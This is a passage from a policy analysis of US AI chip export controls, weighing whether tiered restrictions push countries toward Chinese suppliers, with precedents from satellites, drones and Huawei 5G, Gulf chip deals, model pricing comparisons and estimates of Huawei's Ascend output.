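Glueck's 2026 essay focuses mainly on what happens after the first sale. Foreign revenue helps a Chinese supplier improve its products, and customers who have trained staff and written software for those products find it hard to switch. Villasenor described the same cycle for American suppliers, whose sales abroad pay for the next generation of American chips. Huang had a related worry about programmers. Huang estimated that half of the world's AI developers are in China and wanted them to build on Nvidia's chips.

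If this argument is right, exports should become a noticeable part of Huawei's chip income, and countries that bought Ascend chips during a shortage should keep buying them after American chips are available again.

The claim about revenue looks weak for now. Chips are so scarce in China that Huawei can probably sell everything it makes at home, so a foreign order would mostly displace a Chinese one. Controls on China itself have helped Chinese chipmakers far more. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% during President Biden's four years in office, Huang said in the BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'*. Huang treated this as proof that restrictions create competitors. It is decent evidence for China, where the government wants local suppliers to succeed, but much weaker evidence for Malaysia or Brazil, which have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to promote.

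Smith and Glueck both point to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier in much of the world. This is good evidence of lock-in, because governments that later wanted to remove Huawei equipment found it very expensive. But Glueck attributes Huawei's rise to low prices and state-backed loans, and does not mention any American refusal to sell. That explanation implies that the United States could lose the market even if it abolished every chip quota.

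### Satellites after 1999

Critics of export controls have a better precedent in commercial satellites. In 1998 Congress passed a law that reclassified satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. In March 1999 the Department of Commerce transferred control over exports of commercial communications satellites to the State Department. To sell a television satellite abroad, an American company then had to follow the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting arms.

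The American share of the market then fell, though sources disagree about how far. A 2000 column in the trade magazine Via Satellite counted contracts for geostationary satellites, while the magazine's 2008 article *ITAR* used the Satellite Industry Association's figures for manufacturers. The Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* relied on a study published in 2001. The Space Review and Breaking Defense compared longer periods.

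| Source | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite, 2000 | 75% of contracts, 1995–99 | 38%, January–July 2000 |
| Los Angeles Times | about 75%, 1999 | 45%, 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before the change | 50% |
| Via Satellite, 2008 | 61%, 2000 | 41%, 2005 |
| Breaking Defense, citing CSIS | about 70% | under 30%, 2008 |

The sources give three different shares for all or part of 2000, from 38% to 61%, so comparing a starting figure from one with a final figure from another would be misleading. Within each source, the share falls by at least 20 percentage points.

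European manufacturers already sold satellites that did the same job as American ones, and some advertised theirs as free of ITAR, according to a 2010 speech by the defence secretary, Robert Gates, that CSIS quotes. The Space Review found that Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites subject to the American rules and bought European ones instead. Foreign companies also learned to make parts they had once bought from America, such as radios and star trackers, the cameras used to work out which way a satellite is pointing. Reinsch, who then led a trade group that lobbied for open markets, told Via Satellite (2011) that the market share that had gone to foreign companies was "permanently lost".

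Sources disagree about how much of this the controls caused. The 2001 study attributed most of the damage to them, whereas The Space Review called them a significant part of the explanation but not all of it. World revenue from satellite manufacturing was also falling, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so one bad year is weak evidence, but a low share that lasted until 2008 is harder to attribute to chance.

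The best-known estimate of the controls' cost is probably too high. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, calculated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, or a fifth of a $10 billion market. A loss that large would mean the controls caused a fall of about 20 points in market share, which is the entire decline in the association's figures for 2000 to 2005. European companies would surely have won some of those orders even without the controls.

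The satellite case therefore supports the claim that foreign suppliers fill the gap and that the excluded customers are lost for the long term, provided that a comparable product is available in quantity. European manufacturers could offer one in 1999, but it is much more doubtful that Huawei can do so in AI chips. The orders also went largely to American allies, so the loss was more commercial than strategic. And because the ITAR rules covered allies and non-aligned states alike, the episode provides no evidence on whether a low ranking offends states.

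### Armed drones in the Middle East

The drone precedent is closer politically because the buyers were states that deal with both powers and the rival supplier was China. When the tier rule came out, Breaking Defense (2025) noted the parallel and said American export limits were "arguably" the reason Chinese drones had spread so widely.

Washington long treated large armed drones like missiles. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries, members refuse by default to export unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, such as the American Reaper. China never joined the regime. In the 2010s the United States turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan and the Emirates, among others, and Chinese manufacturers sold their CH-4 and Wing Loong models to both countries and to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

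Here too a rival product was available, and it was good enough for the strikes and patrols these governments planned. But Iraq or Egypt might have bought Chinese drones even if Washington had agreed to sell its own, because the Chinese models cost a fraction of the price of a Reaper and came with fewer conditions on their use. That explanation works less well for the Emirates, which could afford Reapers and had asked for American drones first.

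Buyers of Chinese drones were less locked in than Glueck's account of 5G would suggest. Jordan had put its Chinese drones up for sale by 2019, and in 2020 the Emirates were still trying to buy a newer version of the Reaper. Switching would be harder for a ministry that has fitted its software and staff to one make of AI chip than for an air force, which can replace a few dozen drones without rebuilding everything around them.

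## The argument that tiers keep states on American technology

Defenders of the tier rule agreed with its critics that most countries want AI badly, but thought this would keep those countries on American technology. They argued that if the best chips are American and no rival can supply comparable ones in quantity, buyers will accept conditions to get them, which could include giving up Chinese suppliers. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), which the think tank RAND published the day after the rule's release, called compute a "strategic leverage point". The Carnegie Endowment described the intended targets as "geopolitical swing states", which would adopt American technology standards in exchange for chips.

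A month earlier, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) had described control, diffusion and leverage as competing strategies for exporting AI. The tier rule combined all three by withholding chips from China, letting small orders go almost everywhere, and making the largest orders depend on concessions.

### Why a buyer would accept conditions

In the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, of the think tank CNAS, responded to the warning that China would fill the gap. Heim estimated that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910B, was at least four years behind Nvidia's best, and he thought its software was worse too. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a customer who switches to Huawei has to rework those programs for Huawei's tools. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND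 consultant interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, doubted that an AI company in Thailand would have the skills to do that. He added that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to fill orders even from Baidu and Tencent at home.

Heim also looked for Chinese chips in use. A database from the research group Epoch AI listed about 800 AI models and gave the hardware for 250 of them, of which only two had been trained on Ascend chips. A colleague of Heim's who surveyed data centres around the world found few with Chinese chips, and Goodrich said nobody had found one outside China with the power of even 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, so this is good evidence that Huawei was exporting very little at scale in January 2025. It is weaker evidence about small installations that only run models.

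Goodrich warned that China might send a few Ascend chips to prominent projects abroad to make the rule look like a failure. That is a good reason to pay more attention to the total number of chips China exports than to announcements.

Goodrich expected buyers who disliked the licensing process to choose Nvidia's H20, which was below the control threshold and good enough for running models. This supports only half of the defenders' case, because such buyers would stay on American hardware and software but give Washington nothing in return.

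Egan accepted that the rule would damage trust in American technology but doubted that many governments would pay to escape it. She pointed to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had discussed their dependence on China for eight or nine years without diversifying much. The comparison shows how long dependence can last when alternatives are expensive, but it is less reassuring for chips, because a rival government is already paying to build an alternative.

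### What Washington wanted in return

The conditions mainly protected model weights, the files that training produces. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing, but a thief who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. American companies have good reasons to put weights abroad, since a chatbot responds faster from a nearby data centre and some countries require their citizens' data to stay within their borders. According to its preamble, which the law firm King & Spalding quotes, the rule aimed to ensure that the most advanced American weights left the country "only under stringent security conditions".

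Officials also wanted to know where the chips were, because anyone with enough of them in one place can train an advanced model. BIS had no reliable list of the world's large clusters. Goodrich described reports of a data centre whose owners passed an Nvidia inspection and then shipped everything out. Under the tier rule, validated end users would have had to account for their chips twice a year and allow inspections.

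BIS was also interested in ways to check a chip's location remotely by timing its response to a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a computer in Abu Dhabi within four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of that computer and can't be in Shanghai.

A chip's location does not show who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from anywhere. Heim therefore valued the continuing relationship with validated operators, who would have to check their customers. CSIS described a cruder safeguard: limiting chips everywhere would leave less surplus computing power that could reach China, so officials would not have to police every data centre.

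Washington asked for more concessions as a buyer's plans grew. Small orders required none, but a doubled country quota or a large allowance for a local company did. Goodrich pointed out that even the basic quota of 50,000 H100s was enough for a very powerful machine, since the supercomputer that models nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, has 44,000 processors. This answers the complaint that the rule left Tier 2 countries with too few chips. But it also means the United States had little to bargain with in a country that wanted only 5,000.

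Keeping advanced training in the United States and allied countries conflicted with the bargain. Sullivan did not want training to move offshore as chip and battery production had, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*. So the 7% limit would have applied to Microsoft even in a Tier 2 country that met every security standard. A government has less reason to work toward a higher tier if it can't reach one. Heim supported the rule but found Tier 1 too rigid, and wanted published conditions for joining it.

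### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

The best evidence on whether the bargain works comes from the Gulf. The chairman of G42, an Emirati AI company, is Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Until 2024 the company built its data centres with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm held about $100 million of ByteDance shares, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). In 2024 G42 began to remove the equipment and sell its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested about $1.5 billion in G42 the same year and took a seat on its board.

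This is almost the reverse of what critics of export controls expected, and it was expensive, since G42 had to replace working hardware.

The United States may have gained less security than this suggests. Mattone reports that, according to the Financial Times, American intelligence concluded in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. Inspectors can check whether a company has removed its Huawei servers much more easily than they can check whether its staff still share what they know.

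G42 made these concessions under the 2023 licence requirement, before the tier rule existed. They are evidence that controlling chips gives Washington leverage, but not that sorting all countries into tiers adds to it. Heim argued that the tier rule would improve on the G42 negotiation by publishing terms that the government had settled in private. The rule's withdrawal left that claim untested, and the Gulf states went back to negotiating their own deals.

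### The chip agreements of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the region, the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with American partners. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each allocation comes to

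35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP,

or more than two and a half times the tier rule's basic quota for a whole country. But under the tier rule an approved national operator could have had 5.06 billion TPP by 2027, so the allocation was generous without being outside what its authors had envisaged.

The companies' plans are much larger than these approvals. Humain said the same day that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allocation. Installation has been slower. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips, with the first phase due by the end of the year and large deployments from mid-2027. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as "expected to operate" in 2026. These authorisations and schedules don't show how many chips have arrived.

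In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of two country groups that face extra restrictions and into a favoured one. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, although this exemption doesn't cover state-owned companies, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, don't need a licence either. Other buyers still do.

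The approvals for G42 and Core42 depend on both firms becoming American companies by April 2027. G42 had already had to give up Chinese suppliers in 2024. The Emirates have also committed to protecting American technology from diversion, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

Even so, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls. Washington can still withdraw the approvals, but it has given up the chance to set conditions on each large shipment to G42.

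### Leverage or wealth

The official reasons for the July decision went well beyond chip security. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department cited the Emirates' help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, their trade with the United States, and investments there that it valued at more than $1 trillion. Countries without an air base near Iran or a sovereign wealth fund can't offer similar military help or investment.

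Private financial ties may also have affected the UAE's access to chips. Mattone writes that entities linked to Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the president's inauguration. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS also promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investor that had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt. The timing doesn't prove that these investments influenced the decision, but it makes the July terms poor evidence that security concessions alone earn access.

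The earlier history is harder to explain by wealth. The Emirates were just as rich in 2023, when they could not get the chips they wanted, and G42 got them only after breaking with Chinese suppliers. Wealth probably did make the concessions affordable, since a company with billions to spend can replace its Huawei equipment and still attract Microsoft as an investor. It also explains why American companies lobbied for these sales. Goodrich noted that technology executives were visiting the Gulf for its cash reserves, not for its number of internet users.

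Saudi Arabia complicates the argument that chip access gives the United States leverage. Humain got the same allocation as G42 on the same day, so G42's costly break with China brought it no visible advantage over Humain, unless Humain had made comparable promises. The Gulf can't provide the clearest test, which would be a poor country that removed its Chinese equipment and received a large allocation in return.

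Most likely, chip restrictions gave Washington leverage over G42 in 2024, but by 2026 the Emirates had enough to offer in other areas to bargain away much of the restriction.

### How long the leverage lasts

The rule's supporters accepted that leverage weakens as other suppliers improve. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and makes the kind of closed models whose weights the rule protected, urged the government in 2025 to act at once because the gap between American and Chinese chips was still large. Heim wanted annual checks on Chinese supply, and thought the rule would most likely fail if officials assumed that China's weakness would last. Chris McGuire, a technology official in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk in *AI Hardware Net Assessment* later in 2025 that he still thought Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia.

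Some concessions made in exchange for American chips would outlast the American lead in chips. If Huawei had a competitive chip in 2028, G42 would still have to pay to remove its American equipment before it could use Huawei's. But an operator would have less reason to keep a promise to screen customers or admit inspectors once it could buy chips elsewhere. Most of the conditions that protect model weights and prevent diversion are promises of this kind, so they would probably fail first.

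When Washington uses its leverage over buyers, it also gives them a reason to escape that leverage. Heim acknowledged that Washington can cut off access for countries that rent American computing power. An American official sees that as a safeguard, but an Indian or Brazilian official may see it as the best argument for a second supplier. This is why Egan, in CNAS (2025), called compute the most effective American lever but said that the United States also needed to build partnerships and could not rely on restrictions alone.

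The defenders' case is weaker for poorer states. Goodrich doubted that a cloud company in Nepal would get through the approval process, and asked whether it should be building an AI data centre at all. He thought a country such as Thailand would gain more by spending $5 billion on using AI throughout its economy than on owning the hardware, since banks and hospitals can rent what they need from American companies.

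That may be good economic advice, but it leaves Washington with little influence over the country's other suppliers. A ministry can rent computing power from Amazon without applying for anything that would require it to remove Huawei equipment from its phone network. If it wanted a large allocation of chips, replacing the network might cost more than the chips were worth to it.

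## The argument that price, openness and hedging explain Chinese adoption

Critics and defenders of the tier rule both assumed that American chip policy largely decides whose AI other countries use. A third view is that Chinese technology would have spread much as it has even if Washington had never sorted countries into tiers. In one version of this view, companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, downloadable and good enough. In the other, governments buy from both powers to avoid depending on either. If an American supplier undercuts a Chinese one, a company that only wants a low price will switch, but a government that is hedging will pay extra to keep both.

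### What a developer gets from a Chinese model

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 under a licence that lets developers modify the model as well as run it, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态* (吕, 2026). CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* points out that developers could already adapt an earlier version, K2.6, to any language. This helps a company whose customers speak Hausa or Tamil if the closed models handle those languages badly. A company that has downloaded the weights also keeps them whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government does later.

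Kimi's quality is close to that of the best American models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the October version scored 55 on an index of AI ability, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic moved further ahead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. A gap of that size probably matters little for drafting letters or sorting customer complaints.

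### What a billion tokens cost

Developers bill for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a firm sends a model 800 million tokens a month and gets 200 million back. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, so the monthly bill is

800 × $8 + 200 × $40 = $14,400.

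The table uses the latest list prices from October and November 2026 and ignores discounts for repeated prompts.

| Option | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, through Moonshot's paid interface | $2 / $10 | $3,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on eight rented Nvidia B300s | charged by the hour | $63,400 |

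The last row is so high because the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and a server with eight H100s has only 0.64 terabytes of chip memory. Eight B300s have enough. Each rents for about $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the server rents for roughly $63,400 a month (8 × $10.85 × 730 hours). The firm pays this whether the server is busy or idle, and it would also need engineers to run it.

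At this mix of input and output, self-hosting becomes cheaper than Fable above about 4.4 billion tokens a month, and cheaper than Moonshot's own interface above about 17.6 billion. One server might not handle the second volume. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, running on eight B300s, took 100.5 seconds to process ten simultaneous prompts of 64,000 tokens each. At that rate, about 6,400 prompt tokens a second, the server could process 17 billion in a month of continuous use. To break even with Moonshot, it would have to process 14 billion prompt tokens and also generate 3.5 billion output tokens. However, the test used random text, which made one speed-up technique nearly useless, and *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers have since raised the model's output speed by 1.5 to 2 times on similar chips. A very large company with steady traffic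 could therefore save money by self-hosting, but an ordinary firm would lose money.

Smaller open models are cheaper to host. One that fits on a single B200, at $9.52 an hour, costs about $6,950 a month. That is less than half the Fable bill but nearly twice the Kimi bill.

Prices per token understate the cost gap between Fable and Kimi, because Fable uses more tokens on each task. Fable cost $26.54 per test task at its highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But Fable did the tasks better, and few firms would run it at that setting for routine work.

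The commercial argument explains a choice of Kimi over Fable better than a choice of Kimi over GPT-6.1 Sol, an American model with the same price per token. A firm that picks Kimi over Sol must want something besides a low price, such as better results on its own tasks or the option of hosting the model later. If it uses Moonshot's interface, it sends its data to a Chinese company and can lose access, just as it could with OpenAI. It can avoid both problems only by hosting the model, which at this size usually means renting American chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the usual choice in countries without much compute is between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to a provider abroad.

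### Hedging as insurance

Governments may accept higher costs to stay independent. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik describes hedging as insurance. A hedging state refuses to take sides and offsets its favours to one power with favours to the other, so it has something to fall back on if either relationship fails. In exchange, the state has to pay for two systems and accept that it will annoy both governments.

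In AI, hedging means insuring against being cut off. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that whoever controls a network's hub can watch its users and disconnect them. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, draws on their argument and calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both powers. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out whom it depends on in each layer of the AI stack and finds additional suppliers.

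Buying from both powers doesn't always reduce the risk. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and that the two risks are independent. A ministry with an American cloud and a Chinese cloud, each able to do the whole job, loses its service only if both cut it off:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

If it instead runs its software on an American cloud and calls a Chinese model over the internet, it needs both suppliers, and the risk is

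1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

Downloading the Chinese model reduces this to 10%, because nobody can take the model back. So a state that combines American chips with Chinese open weights gains some independence in models but none in chips.

Countries that want to hedge may also want useful AI soon, and these aims can conflict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, has said that Africa is open to deals with any supplier that can deliver AI chips, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. He seems to be responding to a shortage of chips more than trying to balance the United States and China.

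### The Oxford census of AI compute

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, three researchers with ties to Oxford, studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market, three each from the United States, China and Europe. They used the companies' customer websites to find which locations offered AI chips. For each country, they asked how much public AI compute was on its territory, which country's companies owned the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips.

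Researchers found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

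American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 22 of the regions were in China, so Chinese companies ran at least 17 abroad. The same subtraction shows that American companies ran at least 61 outside the United States. Chinese clouds were a real alternative in some places, though a smaller one.

Countries had much less choice of chips. American firms supplied more than 95% of the AI chips, and only the United States and China had suppliers of their own, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. The other 31 host countries therefore relied almost entirely on American designs. A government that rented from both Amazon and Alibaba had two cloud suppliers, but both probably depended on Nvidia.

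The census leaves out smaller local clouds and companies' private clusters, so it overstates dependence on foreign operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimated that American companies operate 48%, weighted by investment, of a broader sample of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. The American share of foreign AI regions in the Oxford census is higher, at least 61 of 106, or 58%.

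*Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares economic forces, pressure from the great powers and host governments' own strategies as explanations for why countries attach themselves to American or Chinese clouds. It concludes that economics and the hosts' strategic interests mattered more than great-power rivalry. This is the best quantitative support for the third view. But the paper was last revised in January 2025, the month the tier rule came out, so it can't show how governments responded to being ranked. It also covers data centres, which companies plan years ahead, so its findings may not apply to AI models, which a developer can switch in an afternoon.

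### China's offer of shared development

Beijing began courting the countries in Washington's middle tier well before the rule that put them there. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a group of states at the UN to pursue the same aim. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

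This language appeals to governments that resent their limited access to chips. At the BRICS summit in Rio that same month, President Lula of Brazil said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. He was asking for a say in making the rules, though, and did not commit Brazil to Chinese products. Countries such as Kenya also lack compute, and China's declarations rarely promise specific amounts of it. The declarations make it easier for a minister to justify buying Chinese technology, but the minister still needs a product to buy and a way to pay for it.

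### Who kept Huawei's 5G equipment

The United States has tried before to steer other governments away from Chinese technology. From 2018 it urged them to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that Beijing could force the company to spy or disrupt service. Australia, a close ally, barred Huawei in August 2018 because of the risk that the company would have to follow a foreign government's orders. Britain at first allowed Huawei a limited role, but reversed that decision in July 2020 after new American export controls threatened the company's chip supply and British security officials concluded that they could no longer rely on its products. British operators have until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks.

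Non-aligned states went different ways, mostly for local reasons:

- India said in 2019 that any supplier could join its 5G trials. In 2021 it approved trials without Huawei, but announced no formal ban. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly clash on the border in between.
- Brazil let Huawei supply commercial networks, where operators already used a lot of its equipment and warned of the cost of replacing it. The government planned a separate secure network for itself under rules that in effect excluded Huawei. American officials had offered finance for buying from Huawei's rivals.
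- South Africa kept Huawei. President Cyril Ramaphosa said in 2019 that the country could not let the American dispute hold back its economy, and local operators had asked the government to help protect their supply.
- Malaysia's prime minister at the time, Mahathir Mohamad, said in 2019 that his country would use Huawei's technology as much as possible. In 2021 a state-owned company nevertheless chose Ericsson to build the first national 5G network.

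The United States did not place these four countries in different tiers, yet each made a different choice. Price and installed equipment explain much of the choice in Brazil and South Africa. In India, a border conflict explains more than any American argument does. Brazil's split between public and commercial networks looks most like hedging.

The comparison with AI is limited. On mobile networks, Washington was asking countries not to buy a Chinese product, and it had no large American maker to offer instead. The tier rule restricted sales of an American product that these countries already preferred. A buyer who is refused a sale has a more direct reason to look for another supplier than one who is advised against a purchase.

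### When exclusion changes the price

Price and hedging are not fully separate from American policy, because access rules affect both. A firm that chooses an American model has to consider the chance of losing it. Suppose that moving to another supplier in a hurry would cost the firm $200,000, and that it puts the risk at 5% a year. The expected loss is

0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000 a year,

or about $830 a month. Added to the $3,600 bill for GPT-6.1 Sol, that makes the American model 23% more expensive than its list price. Against a Chinese model that costs the same and that the firm could host itself in an emergency, this might settle the choice. A firm that wants Fable's extra ability would hardly notice it.

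In June 2026 Washington gave foreign buyers a reason to raise their estimate of that risk. It had generally not restricted online use of closed models, but on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026). Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Anthropic had a successor on general sale by November, but foreign buyers, such as banks in Mumbai or São Paulo, now know that Washington can cut off their access overnight.

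The order applied to all foreigners, so a German company had as much reason to worry as a Brazilian one. The order therefore supports the claim that exclusion encourages hedging, but not the narrower claim that sorting countries into tiers encourages it.

Chip restrictions have a more mixed effect on price. If they make compute scarcer in Malaysia or Brazil, local firms will pay more to host any model, including a Chinese one that runs on Nvidia chips. Those firms might use a paid API instead, and the cheapest good option could be American or Chinese.

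## What Huawei and the Digital Silk Road can supply abroad

Huawei is by far the most likely seller of Chinese chips to countries that can't get American ones, but it can't make enough to meet demand in China. Chinese companies can more easily supply cloud services, data centre buildings and networks, often with loans from Chinese state banks. Many of these projects are part of the Digital Silk Road, Beijing's programme of support for digital projects abroad.

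### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. Stockpiles may explain much of the difference if Kessler counted only what Chinese factories could produce. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the 910C, used processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled.

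Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips from Huawei and 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the edges of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

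The tier rule capped each country at 50,000 H100s, equivalent to about 6% of Huawei's output for 2026. Huawei could supply that much to one favoured country if it left some Chinese customers short. Doing the same for all six countries that CSIS thought the rule would hurt most would take the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, about a third of the year's output. The Gulf's needs are larger still. In November 2025 Washington authorised 70,000 GB300s for G42 and Humain, equal to about 266,000 H100s, and the companies regard those as a first instalment.

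Huawei could surely fill a small order for a project that Beijing cared about, since 3,000 Ascend chips are only 0.2% of a year's production. Jimmy Goodrich's warning about showcase deliveries therefore still applies.

### Memory and manufacturing

Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Since December 2024 American controls have restricted its sale to China, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to make it in quantity. Epoch's estimate for 2026 therefore depends on four supplies of memory:

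| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, barely more than it makes now.

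Processor dies are the other difficulty. SMIC, the main Chinese chip foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's. Defects also make large dies expensive. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−defect density × area). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, 26% of dies the size of the 910C's (6.65 square centimetres) would be free of defects, compared with 45% of dies the size of the 950's (4 square centimetres). Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, despite some loss of performance. Huawei's phone chips also compete with its AI chips for the same factories. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has conceded that China's advanced capacity can't meet demand for both, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on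 the Ascend shortage.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's current output at about 25 times Huawei's, so a hundredfold increase in production would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore seems to go too far in claiming that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. But nobody expects Huawei's production to grow that much by 2027.

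The end of the decade is harder to predict. Epoch roughly estimates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is more than half of what Nvidia makes today. China might then have chips to spare, but a government that loses access to American chips in 2026 would not know for another four years.

### What a foreign buyer would get

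The Ascend 950DT can do about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and fewer than the 910C is rated for. Its memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes a second, is much better, and bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can generate text.

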